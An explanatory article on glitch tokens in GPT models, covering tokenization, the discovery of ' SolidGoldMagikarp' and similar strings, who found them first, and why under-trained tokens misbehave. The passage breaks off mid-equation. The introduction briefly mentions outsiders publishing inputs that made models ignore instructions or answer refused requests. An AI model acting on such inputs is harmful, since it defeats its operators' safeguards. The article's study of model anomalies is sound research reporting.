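# Glitch tokens and other anomalies in deployed language models found by people outside the developers

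## How a language model is built and what an outsider can see of it

A large language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text. Its developer trains it on a very large amount of writing, adjusts it to follow instructions, and then offers it to the public, usually through a chat page and an API (application programming interface), which lets other programs send text to the model and get text back. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their models before and after release, using their own staff and contracted testers. People outside these companies have still kept finding odd behaviour in released models.

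The best-known of these anomalies are glitch tokens. A token is a chunk of text that a model handles as one unit. *Glitch Tokens* (2023), an entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of the early work appeared, defines glitch tokens as those that cause anomalous output. In early 2023, two researchers on a training programme reported that OpenAI's GPT models could not repeat certain tokens, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", and answered with evasions or insults. Other outsiders published inputs that made a model ignore its instructions or answer requests it would normally refuse. Later, users of commercial chatbots noticed changes of tone, names that a chatbot would not print, and faults in the software that runs the models. Judging these cases requires knowing roughly how text enters and leaves a model, and how much of that process a given person can see.

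### How a tokenizer cuts text

The tokenizer, a fixed program with a fixed vocabulary, splits text into tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a few bytes. The developer builds it before training the model. Most tokenizers are based on byte-pair encoding, a data compression method from 1994 that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted to language.

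The procedure starts with every word split into single characters, plus a marker for the end of the word. A program counts how often each pair of neighbouring symbols appears and merges the most frequent pair into one new symbol wherever it occurs. It repeats the count and merge for as many rounds as the designer has chosen. The final vocabulary contains the starting characters plus one new entry per merge.

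Sennrich and his co-authors supply a toy corpus of four words: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. In the first round the pair e–s occurs nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". Two other pairs tie with it, and their code takes the one it counted first. With a raised dot for the end of a word, the first eight merges run like this:

| Merge | Pair | Count | New symbol |
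|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | est· |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low |
| 6 | n + e | 6 | ne |
| 7 | ne + w | 6 | new |
| 8 | new + est· | 6 | newest· |

After eight merges, "newest" is a single token because it occurs six times, while "widest" is still four pieces (w, i, d, est·). The merges depend on frequency, not meaning. Suppose the corpus also contained the nonsense string "qzx" twenty times, perhaps as someone's forum username. Each of its pairs would have a count of twenty, so the first three merges would make "qzx" a single token before "est" became one. Once the merges are finished, the vocabulary is fixed. Even if "qzx" never appears in the text the model is trained on, it stays in the vocabulary, and whenever a user types the string, the tokenizer passes it to the model as that single token.

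Merging also leaves unused tokens in the vocabulary. In the toy vocabulary, "ne" and "new" remain although no word in the corpus uses them after the eighth merge. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) found the same thing in the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, where " TheNitrome" is a fragment of the longer token " TheNitromeFan".

Glitch tokens can arise because the tokenizer and the model often learn from different text. Land and Bartolo note that developers usually build the tokenizer separately and on a smaller dataset. They use the term "under-trained tokens" only for tokens that rarely or never appeared in the model's training text. GPT-NeoX 20B, an open model, learned from the same collection of text as its tokenizer, while OLMo v1.7 7B used that tokenizer but trained on other text. Land and Bartolo prompted each model to repeat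 its 993 most suspicious tokens and counted a token as confirmed when the model gave it a probability below 1%. They confirmed 10 in GPT-NeoX and 178 in OLMo. The gap is large and in the expected direction, but it isn't conclusive because the models also differ in other ways.

### From tokens to an answer

Every token has a number, and the model has a table with one row for each token. The row is a list of hundreds or thousands of values called the token's embedding, which the rest of the model receives in place of the text. Training adjusts the rows. Land and Bartolo explain that in models with separate input and output tables, an input row changes only when its token appears in the training text, apart from weight decay, a routine shrinking of parameters that some developers apply. The row of an absent token therefore stays near its starting values or shrinks towards zero.

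On the way out the model condenses the text so far into one list of numbers, *h*, and compares it with the rows of a second table, the unembedding. The score of token *i* is the product of *h* with that token's row. (GPT-2 uses one table for both jobs; the term for this is tied embeddings.) A formula then turns the scores *z* into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

During training, the developer's software slightly adjusts all the parameters to make the token that came next in the text more probable, and repeats this over the whole collection of texts. When the model is used, the program draws one token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

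The *T* in the formula is the temperature, a setting that controls how likely the draw is to pick a token other than the top-scoring one. Take three candidate tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.5 the first rises to 87% and the last falls below 2%. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the program takes the token with the top score. The same input should then always produce the same output, but in practice it may not. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its main API functions, lists a "seed" setting for repeatable answers, now deprecated, and warns that even this does not guarantee determinism. Anyone who sees one strange answer on a chat page, where they cannot set the temperature, has to repeat the question before concluding that the fault is real and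 not an unlucky draw.

After this training, the model is called a base model. It only continues text, so it may follow a question with another question, as if continuing a list on an exam paper. Developers then train it further on examples of instructions with good responses, and on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. The result is an instruct model, which follows requests and also refuses some of them. The tokenizer usually stays the same, so the instruct model keeps the base model's vocabulary, including any under-trained tokens.

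A chat product adds further layers. The company running it writes a system prompt, instructions that the model receives before the user's message and that, according to OpenAI, it should follow whatever the user writes. Separate programs called filters may also check the input and output. OpenAI's API lets a customer attach a second model to a request, and this model can score or block the input and output. Anthropic builds filters into the service itself. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, that model ships with safety classifiers, programs that sort requests by subject, and when the service declines a request, the API labels the result as a refusal and names the policy area.

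So a strange answer may come from the base model's training text, the instruct training, the system prompt, a filter, or the software that runs the model on the company's machines. Someone using a chat page can't tell these causes apart. One of the main complaints in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) is that a person who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot study the filters separately from the rest of the system. Labels like Anthropic's now reduce this problem for people who use the API, but only as far as the developer chooses to label.

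### Four levels of access

What a person can find out depends on where along this path they can look.

| Access | What the person has | What it lets them test |
|---|---|---|
| Chat page | Their own messages and the finished answers | Whether a fault recurs, and whether other users meet it too |
| API | A named model, a system prompt of their own and, on some models, the temperature and the token probabilities | How often the fault occurs over thousands of requests; whether it survives without the chat product's system prompt; which other tokens the model nearly chose |
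| Open weights | The model's parameters and tokenizer, on their own machine | Which embedding rows look untouched; what happens inside the model; what further training changes |
| The developer's logs and training data | Users' conversations, the history of updates, internal test results, the training text | When the fault began, how many users it reached, whether a token ever occurred in training |

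Black-box access covers the chat page and the API when it is used only to send and receive text. The API can offer more. OpenAI's reference page describes one setting that returns the probabilities of up to twenty alternative tokens at each position, and another that adds a bias between −100 and 100 to any token's score. Values at the extremes ban the token or force the model to choose it. A tester can ban a word the model always falls back on and see what it produces instead.

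These tools are becoming less available. In the thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message according to which the model accepts only the default temperature of 1. In another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a member's table shows that reasoning models (those that work through intermediate steps before answering) generally don't accept such settings, with exceptions such as GPT-5.2 when its reasoning is off. According to the 7 October entry in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), requests that set the temperature can fail on the new Claude Haiku 5.5. Experiments at temperature 0, which were routine in early 2023, can't be run on models like these.

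Old models also disappear. OpenAI gives 13 September 2024 as the shutdown date for the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 26 March 2026 for the first dated version of GPT-4, so nobody outside the company can now rerun what people tried on them. A model that stays available may still change under the same name. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, single out silent updates by the provider as what breaks reproducibility for black-box investigators. They recommend keeping the transcripts, the times and the API version, but many outsiders' reports consist of only a screenshot.

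Open weights solve that problem, since a file on one's own disk doesn't change. They also allow a more thorough search than typing prompts, because a short program can inspect all 50,257 rows of GPT-2's table at once. Casper and colleagues make the general point that there are so many possible inputs that black-box testers must guess which ones matter, and so miss unusual failures. But the product is more than its weights, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing because its results show how the system would behave in practice. I expect that the chat page is the right place to establish that users meet a fault, but a poor place to find one that nobody has thought to type or to explain why it happens.

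Writers use "grey-box" for access between black-box and white-box, but they disagree about what it includes. For Casper and colleagues, it means a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as its token probabilities. For Dehghantanha and Homayoun, it means access to the logs and system prompts of a firm that runs someone else's model, but not to the weights. Stating what a person could see is safer than using the term. Dehghantanha and Homayoun define access by the material an investigator can obtain rather than by job title, which makes sense because outsiders can sometimes see what usually only the developer can. For example, OLMo's developers published its training text, so Land and Bartolo could count how often each token occurs in it. For most commercial models, only the developer can do this.

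### Who counts as an outsider, and what to ask of each case

An outsider is anyone who studies or uses a model without working for its developer, on staff or under contract. This includes hobbyists, who work in their spare time with a free account or a downloaded model. Some posts on LessWrong's list are signed only with a pseudonym, such as janus or Lao Mein, so readers can't tell from the name who employs the writer or what access they have. Paying users see the same product every day, so they are well placed to notice changes. Companies that build on an API also have their own logs, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun assert, without giving figures, that incidents are most often discovered at such companies. Academics study models systematically and publish their methods, often with no better access than a paying customer.

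A fellow of a training programme falls somewhere between a hobbyist and an academic. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, reported two months' work at SERI-MATS, a programme that prepares people for research in AI safety. Security firms look for faults as a business, but a firm that a developer hires counts as part of the developer's internal team for that job. Researchers can also be both insiders and outsiders in a single study. Land and Bartolo work at Cohere and tested its Command R models alongside Google's Gemma. The Gemma team released a fix for a tokenizer fault after their report.

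Different people often notice an anomaly first, publish it first and explain it, and the evidence for each of these steps is different. Noticing leaves little trace, perhaps a complaint on a forum or a saved chat, so the earliest known trace shows only that somebody had noticed the anomaly by that date. A publication has a date and an author. Explaining an anomaly requires a test, which requires enough access to the model. Someone who guesses the explanation from the chat page and later turns out to be right deserves some credit, but less than whoever ran the experiment that confirmed it.

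Rumbelow and Watkins called the failure they found "previously undocumented", which a reader can check by searching the public record. No outsider could check whether it was "previously unknown", because that depends on what OpenAI's staff had seen and what was in their files. The lack of a document proves very little about what a developer knew, especially since developers do most evaluations of proprietary models in-house and disclose the methods and results selectively, as Casper and colleagues observe. A quick repair after publication doesn't settle the matter either, since a company may have known of a fault for months and thought it too minor to fix. An account from the developer that dates its own discovery would be better evidence, though the developer has an interest in how the discovery is reported.

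## The discovery of the SolidGoldMagikarp tokens, 2021 to 2023

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, whom the SERI-MATS programme lists as fellows, found the glitch tokens while developing a method for finding prompts that lead a language model to a chosen output. They got a list of strange strings from the published parameters of open models, and only then turned to ChatGPT. So outsiders did not find their best-known anomaly through black-box access alone.

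### Odd strings near the middle of the embedding table

The method borrows an idea from image recognition. A researcher can adjust the pixels of a random image in small steps until a classifier gives "goldfish" the highest possible score, then look at the result to see what the classifier responds to. Text can't be adjusted this way because there are no intermediate steps between one token and another. But a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which a program can change gradually. Rumbelow and Watkins adjusted the embeddings of a prompt, with constraints that kept them close to the embeddings of real tokens.

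This works only if tokens with related meanings have similar embeddings. The fellows saw that they do when they grouped the vocabulary with k-means clustering, which picks a number of starting points, assigns every token to the nearest one, moves each point to the average position of its tokens (the group's centroid), and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Many groups had an obvious theme and were much the same from different random starting points.

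To identify each group's theme, the fellows looked up the real token nearest to its centroid. They got control characters and long strings such as " TheNitromeFan", " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint", rather than typical members of the group, like a colour for a group of colour words. The same few tokens came up run after run. When one of them was nearest to a centroid, it rarely belonged to that centroid's group.

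Their first guess was that the odd tokens had the smallest embeddings, close to the point where every value is zero. That was wrong. Their second guess was that the tokens lay close to the centroid of the whole vocabulary. Writing *e*ᵢ for the embedding of token *i*, and *N* for the 50,257 tokens, the centroid and each token's distance from it are:

c = (1/N) Σᵢ eᵢ  and  dᵢ = ‖eᵢ − c‖

In GPT-J, an open model with the same vocabulary as GPT-2 plus some padding, the average distance is 1.003. The distance for " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.063, about one-sixteenth of that.

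A rough calculation shows why a token near the overall centroid would keep turning up as the closest token to the centroids of different groups. Suppose tokens typically lie at distance 1 from the overall centroid, and one group's centroid lies 0.4 from it. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the spread within a group is nearly at right angles to the group's offset from the overall centroid, so its members lie about 0.92 from their own centroid (0.4² + 0.92² ≈ 1). A token at the overall centroid is 0.4 away, closer than any member. The same holds for other groups, although the token can belong to only one of them. A reader told the fellows about a related pattern that statisticians call hubness, in which a few points in a high-dimensional space become the nearest neighbours of a great many others.

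The second guess did not hold everywhere. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023), a follow-up with the technical details, reports the reverse pattern in GPT2-xl, the largest GPT-2 model. The tokens nearest its centroid are everyday ones such as " It" and " That", while "rawdownload" and " RandomRedditor" are among the most distant. The fellows report that the guess was right for GPT2-small, but even there, four of the twenty tokens farthest from the centroid are on their own list of weird tokens, including "soDeliveryDate" and "natureconservancy". Distance from the centroid was a good clue for finding glitch tokens, but it doesn't define them.

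This work required access to a model's embedding table. OpenAI had published GPT-2's parameters, and the research group EleutherAI had published GPT-J's, but GPT-3's embeddings were private. Because GPT-3 used the same 50,257 tokens as GPT-2, researchers could look for odd strings in the open models and then type them into GPT-3.

Someone with only the chat page would have been unlikely to find one of these tokens. The fellows eventually classed about 133 tokens as truly weird, or one in every 378, and the typed text also had to produce the right token. "rawdownload" directly after a quotation mark is a single token, number 30905, but after a space the tokenizer splits it into " raw" and "download", two ordinary tokens that the model handles correctly. One reader found that ChatGPT repeated such a string correctly without quotation marks and failed with them, and he suspected that the marks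 were the cause. Watkins replied with the tokenizer's output, which explained the difference.

### From one strange answer to the whole vocabulary

The fellows searched Google for some of the strings and found nothing substantial, so they asked ChatGPT. When they asked it to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". It answered "182" for " TheNitromeFan" and " reception" for " guiActiveUn". It gave the same answers over many attempts at the time, but with most of the odd tokens it stopped after printing an opening quotation mark.

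ChatGPT was poorly suited to further testing because it had no temperature setting and, as Rumbelow and Watkins put it, was changing daily. When they first tried " Smartstocks", ChatGPT repeated it as "Followers". A couple of weeks later it answered "406", and it was stalling by the time they published. They moved to davinci-instruct-beta, an instruct version of GPT-3 available through OpenAI's API, where they could set the temperature to 0. They wrote twelve variations on the request "Please can you repeat back the string", some with single quotation marks and some with double.

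The API also made it possible to test every token instead of only those that looked odd in the open models. The search ran in three stages:

1. A program put each of the 50,257 tokens into a request to repeat it and sent the request to davinci-instruct-beta at temperature 0. It then compared answers with requests, ignoring differences such as capital letters and quotation marks. This cleared all but a few thousand tokens.
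2. The fellows put the remaining suspects into lists of 50 and asked ChatGPT to repeat each list as accurately as it could. After this, 374 tokens remained.
3. They divided the 374 into 133 "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused" tokens.

The "merely confused" tokens are mostly pieces of familiar words that rarely appear alone. Asked to repeat "bsite", "ignty" and "ysics", ChatGPT wrote "website", "sovereignty" and "physics". It could print the fragment inside a longer text but had trouble printing it alone. The "truly weird" tokens made ChatGPT stall or produce something unrelated, or made davinci-instruct-beta produce something insulting, sinister or bizarre.

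This search was far more complete than anyone could manage by typing, but the figure of 374 depends on how the stages were combined. The first stage removed any token that davinci-instruct-beta could repeat, even if ChatGPT would have failed on it, and the second could remove tokens that only davinci-instruct-beta failed on. The list therefore favours tokens that both models had trouble with, and a search on either model alone would have produced a different list. The second stage also tested tokens in groups of 50, which is a different task from repeating a single string.

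The count of 133 weird tokens is best read as rough, because the final division was a matter of judgement and the fellows called their own working definition "somewhat fuzzy". Two tokens, " Leilan" and "aterasu", appear both among the 241 merely confused tokens and on the weird list, which grew to 141 entries after publication. The weird list also includes 天, an everyday character meaning "sky" or "heaven", which ChatGPT repeated correctly, with the right meaning, when a reader asked it to.

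### What the models answered

Most of the answers that made the tokens famous came from davinci-instruct-beta. The fellows sorted them into kinds, of which these are typical examples:

| Kind of answer | String the model was to repeat | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | several | "I can't hear you." |
| A different word | " DevOnline" | "dog" |
| Another glitch token | "EStreamFrame" | "The string is 'SpaceEngineers'." |
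| Insult | "StreamerBot" | "You're a jerk." |
| Odd humour | " guiActiveUn" | "You are a banana." |
| Spelling | "oreAndOnline" | "N-E-S-T-A-R-D" |
| Pronunciation | "oreAndOnline" | "It's pronounced 'noun'" |
| Security | several | "You are not authorized to access this information." |
| Religion | " Dragonbound" | "Deity" |

The examples are memorable partly because the fellows chose them. The token " newcom", a fragment of "newcomer", gives a better sense of the ordinary result. The models repeat it without difficulty, yet the fellows estimated that it appeared in about 15% of the many thousands of answers they collected. Three other fragments, "slaught", "senal" and "volunte", also recurred, though less often. GPT-2 and GPT-J did not do this, and the fellows could not look for the cause in GPT-3 because they had no access to its embeddings.

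A model asked to repeat one glitch token sometimes printed another. When davinci-instruct-beta was asked to repeat 龍喚士, which Google Translate renders as "dragon caller", it could produce " Dragonbound", itself a glitch token. When asked for " Dragonbound", it answered only "Deity" under all twelve versions of the request. Rumbelow and Watkins mapped these links for the first 80 or so tokens. Direct requests for the tokens reliably failed, but "unspeakable", the fellows' word for them, is a little too strong. A model could print one token in answer to a request for another, and readers who tried ChatGPT got it to print a few of the strings by asking indirectly.

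The fellows also noticed that some tokens were nested inside others. "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint" contains "cloneembedreportprint", which contains "embedreportprint", which contains "reportprint". When they asked ChatGPT for one of the longer strings, it sometimes printed the beginning and stopped where the next glitch token would have started. The shorter strings are leftovers of the tokenizer's merging, just as " TheNitrome" is a leftover of the merging that produced " TheNitromeFan".

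#### Different answers to the same request

For many of these tokens, the models gave different answers to the same request even at temperature 0. The fellows first saw this with "StreamerBot". When they repeated the request, the model often answered with a line such as "I don't know what you're talking about" instead of the insult. For " guiActiveUn", davinci-instruct-beta gave "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often.

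The fellows guessed that rounding errors caused the answers to vary. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. This usually makes no difference, because the most likely token is well ahead of the next. But if two tokens have probabilities of 30.1% and 29.9%, a tiny error is enough to swap them, and the rest of the answer may then be very different. The fellows supposed that a model with little information would spread its probability over many nearly equal candidates, making such swaps common.

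The guess is reasonable, though they did not test it. They also reported hearing from unnamed "GPT insiders" that such errors were known but rare. If so, some people at the developer already knew of the varying answers, though not necessarily of the tokens that produced them so reliably. A reader added that even on ordinary prompts, the probability of a likely token could vary by about 1% from one call to the next.

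The fellows published their prompts and answers for the first 73 tokens, but they rarely repeated a request more than 15 times, and small changes to the wording or quotation marks often changed the answer completely. Only " Dragonbound" and one other token gave a consistent result across all twelve versions. The results are much stronger evidence that a given token disrupts a given model than that it produces any particular sentence.

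#### Sinister answers and leading questions

People can easily read a hidden meaning into a list of strange strings that produce sinister answers. One reader of the second post gave the tokens to text-davinci-003, a later GPT-3 model, and told it they were a coded language that something had invented to describe itself. The reader asked for a sentence in that language with a translation, and the model produced a speech by "a powerful being" that could distribute its code across the universe.

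Another reader suggested replacing the glitch tokens with random strings or ordinary tokens as a control. The first reader instead left the list out, and the model still wrote a speech, this time by "a sentient being, striving to reach my highest potential". The theme had come from the question, and the tokens had added little beyond vocabulary. The reader described the result as both disappointing and reassuring.

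This was a single comparison, but it is a useful check on the more ominous answers in the fellows' posts. GPT2-xl, a base model like GPT2-small and GPT-J, sometimes responded to the requests by claiming to be the most powerful entity in the universe. Without the same request for ordinary strings, it is hard to tell how much of such an answer comes from the token and how much from a small model's tendency to become incoherent.

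### Measuring the failure in open models

Asking a base model to repeat something is a poor test, so the fellows used three-shot prompting, which puts three worked examples before the real case. Each example showed a string, an arrow and the same string again. The three strings were "Turntable", " expectation" with its leading space, and the number 215. The fourth line gave the glitch token and an arrow for the model to continue from.

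They ran this on 85 anomalous tokens, and on 100 random English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits for comparison:

| Model | Where its odd tokens tend to lie | Glitch tokens repeated | Words repeated | Nonsense repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | close to the centroid | 18 of 85 (21%) | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT2-xl | far from the centroid | 43 of 85 (51%) | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
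| GPT-J | close to the centroid | 17 of 85 (20%) | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

GPT-J repeated all of the nonsense strings, although they are as meaningless as "cloneembedreportprint". A tokenizer cuts a random string into short, common pieces, which the model can copy one at a time. Unfamiliar or meaningless text is therefore not enough to cause the failure, which depends on the particular token.

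GPT2-xl did much better than the other two, though GPT-J is a far larger model. The fellows suggested that a token's closeness to the centroid might hinder a model from repeating it. The figures fit this idea, but the three models also differ in size and training, and the fellows offered it only as something to investigate further. Others took some weeks to work out how a token ends up at its position and why that position matters.

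### Who saw the tokens first

Rumbelow and Watkins date their work to "the past two months" in their first post, published on 5 February 2023, and to January 2023 in their second. Adam Scherlis, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had seen the same outliers more than a year earlier. He wrote notes on the embeddings of the smallest version of GPT-2 in December 2021 and published them, nearly unedited, in 2022.

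Scherlis came to the tokens by a different route, asking what GPT-2 would do with only its embedding table and none of its layers. GPT-2 uses the same embeddings for input and output, so in this stripped model the score of token *j* after token *i* is the product of their embeddings, eᵢ · eⱼ. Almost every token scores highest with itself, so the model repeats its input. An exception arises when another token's embedding points in nearly the same direction and is longer. If *u* = (1, 0) and *v* = (2, 0.1), then u · u = 1 but u · v = 2, so a model that receives *u* outputs *v*.

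Many of the exceptions had a simple explanation, such as a word with a leading space turning into the same word without it. The others looked like scraps of machine-readable text. Several of the strings Scherlis picked out, including "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" and "natureconservancy", later appeared on the fellows' list. He had seen GPT-2's embeddings fail to repeat some of these tokens fourteen months before the fellows' post, though only in a version of the model with no practical use.

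Scherlis also noted that many of the odd tokens with short embeddings were clustered in one small region, which he compared to a wastebasket for tokens the model did not need. He suggested that these tokens might have been common in the text used to build the tokenizer but missing from the text used to train the model. He then gave evidence against this explanation. Given "natureconservancy", the GPT-3 base model davinci produced the address of a real image on the Nature Conservancy's website, and given "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", it produced product data from a bridal shop. A model that had never been trained on these strings should not be able to do this, and Scherlis attributed it to GPT-3's greater size.

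He may have missed the failure because he let davinci continue from the string instead of asking it to repeat the string, and because he chose two tokens with unusually long embeddings. The many tokens in the wastebasket had short embeddings, so the test revealed little about them. When the subject came up again in early 2023, he wrote that he had not checked how the models behaved on those tokens, and that it was probably worth doing.

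The pseudonymous researcher janus posted about ChatGPT and " SolidGoldMagikarp" on Twitter on 29 January 2023, judging by the number in the post's address. Scherlis saw the post and, by 4 February, wrote a short note. He proposed asking ChatGPT whether the writer G. K. Chesterton wanted to " SolidGoldMagikarp" the wealth of industrial civilisation, since ChatGPT would read the word as "distribute". He repeated the explanation that the string appeared in the text used to build the tokenizer but was almost absent from ChatGPT's training text.

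Both came before the fellows' post, but they are not evidence of a separate discovery. In *Anomalous Tokens Reveal the Original Identities of Instruct Models* (2023), janus names the two fellows as the discoverers and describes the discovery in the same order, from GPT-J's embeddings to questions for GPT-3. The fellows' first post quotes janus on how "deranged" the instruct models were, so janus and the fellows had been exchanging observations before it appeared. Word of the token probably reached Twitter from the fellows' work.

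In a Twitter thread that includes a post dated 2 February 2023, someone names " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a favourite token, adds that it has been a single token since GPT-2, and credits @nabla_theta, the handle of Leo Gao, who was then a researcher at OpenAI. If Gao found the token independently, a member of the developer's own staff noticed it at about the same time as the fellows, and perhaps earlier.

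The credit to Gao is limited evidence of what OpenAI knew. Anyone can see that " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a single entry in GPT-2's public vocabulary file without running a model. The thread also invites readers to try to get GPT-3 to repeat the token, but it does not make clear whether Gao supplied that observation or only the string, or when. He may also have heard about it from someone who knew the fellows. At least one person at OpenAI probably knew of the odd token by early February, but one remark on Twitter cannot establish whether the company knew of the failure as a fault in its products.

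Other people had seen something similar without knowing what it was. The maker of TPPStreamerBot, a bot whose name is on the fellows' list, recognised it and wrote in to explain. The bot copied the streamer's chat messages to a Reddit feed for fans of Twitch Plays Pokémon, in which viewers together control a Pokémon game by typing commands. Some time before, its maker had typed a username into Talk to Transformer, a website for trying out a text generator. The output contained the bot's name and imitated the format of its posts, although the maker had never used that username in connection with the bot.

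This account is first-hand, but it is undated and written from memory. It also describes a model producing the string unprompted, whereas the fellows' model could not produce it on request. The unprompted output suggests that the model behind the website was trained on some of the bot's posts, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that all these strings were missing from the training text. Another reader pointed to a thread from a couple of weeks earlier on Reddit's ChatGPT forum, in which users seemed to have found a similar token by accident, but the reader wasn't sure that it was the same phenomenon.

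Scherlis shares credit for the discovery with Rumbelow and Watkins. He was the first on record to pick out the group of tokens and to guess at the mismatch, and his notes are reliably dated. Rumbelow and Watkins were the first to show in detail that released models break on these tokens, to test the whole vocabulary and to publish a list that others could use. They needed both the open embeddings, which supplied the first strings, and the API, which made the full search possible. Scherlis could look at the same embeddings and also had access to davinci, but he didn't ask the model to say the tokens.

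### The press and the patch

The story reached the general press in February. Vice's *ChatGPT Can Be Broken by Entering These Strange Words* (2023) reported that two researchers had found keywords that would "break" ChatGPT, and listed evasion, insults and bizarre humour among ChatGPT's responses. The article confused two models, which made the fault look more dramatic to the public than it was. ChatGPT mostly stalled or substituted a word, while nearly all of the insults and jokes in the fellows' post came from davinci-instruct-beta, which users had to pick from an extended menu in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out models.

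On 14 February 2023, nine days after the first post appeared, Rumbelow and Watkins added a note at the top that ChatGPT appeared to have been patched. In a comment under the second post, Watkins wrote that Rumbelow had alerted him that morning to a change that seemed to have happened overnight. A reader had already remarked that ChatGPT no longer had trouble repeating the strings. All of them were judging from ChatGPT's behaviour, so their remarks don't establish who ordered the change or whether it was a response to the post.

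The failures may have stopped because ChatGPT changed models, rather than because of a deliberate fix. OpenAI had recently released tiktoken, software for cutting text into tokens, which included a new vocabulary of about 100,000 entries. If ChatGPT had moved to a model built on that vocabulary, the tokenizer would have split " SolidGoldMagikarp" into several ordinary tokens, and the failure would have disappeared. Either a new model or a deliberate fix could explain a sudden change affecting all the strings at once, and outsiders couldn't see which model was answering on a given day.

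The older GPT-3 models kept the old vocabulary. Watkins wrote that the tokens were "just as glitchy" on the Playground, and the research continued there.

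## Why the tokens misbehave and how the cause was found

When the two SERI-MATS fellows published their list, they could explain only part of it. They guessed that OpenAI had built the vocabulary from raw web text but trained the models on more carefully chosen text, so some tokens had barely appeared in training. Scherlis's notes contained much the same guess. The fellows said they had no good argument for why such tokens would cluster near the centroid. Over the following weeks, readers filled many of the gaps, some by tracing the strings to their sources and others by working out what training does to a token that never appears.

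### Where the strings came from

One commenter found a GitHub repository for a bot that maintained the leaderboard of r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards, one number per comment. The leaderboard included the known glitch tokens SolidGoldMagikarp, TheNitromeFan, RandomRedditorWithNo, Smartstocks and Adinida, as well as davidjl123, a name the fellows had not listed. When the commenter asked ChatGPT about davidjl123, it broke off early or misread the name, as it did with the others. Finding a new glitch token through the leaderboard was better evidence of a connection than finding the known ones there.

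The leading counters had each posted tens or hundreds of thousands of comments containing only a number. Their usernames would be frequent enough in a dump of Reddit comments to become tokens, but anyone choosing good text for training would discard those comments. *Anomalous tokens might disproportionately affect complex language tasks* notes that training collections often leave out the forum for this reason. Only OpenAI could confirm that it did the same.

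Readers and the fellows traced most of the other strings to a few sources:

| Source | Examples | The link |
|---|---|---|
| r/counting | " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan", " Adinida" | Usernames on the leaderboard |
| A bridal shop's web pages | "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", "isSpecialOrderable", "quickShip" | Field names in the code of a page selling a dress |
| Kerbal Space Program, a spaceflight game | " externalToEVAOnly", " guiIcon", "srfN" | Properties in saved games and players' modifications |
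| Rocket League, a video game | "PsyNetMessage" | Crash logs that players posted online |
| Puzzle & Dragons, a Japanese mobile game | " Leilan", " Skydragon", "uyomi" | Names of characters, or parts of names |

The tokens' numbers support these groupings. A tokenizer numbers its merges in the order it makes them, so strings with similar counts get similar numbers. "quickShip" is 39752, "isSpecialOrderable" 39755 and "inventoryQuantity" 39756, as expected if a shop's software printed each label once on every product page. " TheNitrome" is 42089 and " TheNitromeFan" 42090, so the shorter string hardly ever occurred without the longer one.

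Most of this tracing relied on web searches, and some of it went wrong. The fellows attributed "natureconservancy" to a Canadian charity because of the charity's web address. A LessWrong contributor who rechecked the list in 2024 noticed that "assetsadobe" was only two places later in the vocabulary, and concluded that both came from copies of nature.org, the American charity's site. "?????-?????-" still had no known source.

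There is direct evidence for the first half of the explanation, that the strings were common in the text used to build the tokenizer, in the case of Puzzle & Dragons. OpenAI had made public about a fifth of that text, and according to Watkins (2023), in *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon*, a commenter called nostalgebraist found mangled log files from the game in it.

The second half of the explanation, that the tokens were rare in GPT-2's training text, is harder to check because OpenAI did not publish it. Other people built a reconstruction called OpenWebText. *Glitch Token Catalog* counts how many of its 20,610 files contain each token, and the rarest tokens overlap heavily with the fellows' list. OpenWebText is only a reconstruction, but the overlap would be hard to explain if rarity had nothing to do with the failures.

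Some glitch tokens do appear in web text, however. One, made up of the characters Ã and Â repeated to a length of 64, occurs 9,468 times in OpenWebText. Every occurrence comes from archive.org, where the sequence runs for 200,000 characters on a single page. A model can learn to continue the repetition from such a page, but it learns little about how to handle the token elsewhere.

A model may also have learned a string well without learning the token. A colleague of the fellows concluded that GPT-3 had been trained on petertodd.org, the website of the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd. But the glitch token is " petertodd" with a space in front, and the tokenizer would split the name differently in a web address. Such a difference may also explain why the GPT-3 model davinci could produce a real address on the Nature Conservancy's site when Scherlis tested it. He took that result as evidence against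 the mismatch.

### What training does to an unused token

Another commenter set out the mechanism in a few lines. Training lowers a quantity called the loss, L = −log pₜ, where *t* is the token that really came next and pₜ is the probability the model gave it. The software works out how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly (the gradient) and moves the parameter a small step the other way. A token's input embedding eᵢ affects the loss only when the token is in the text that the model is reading, so for an unused token

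∂L/∂eᵢ = 0

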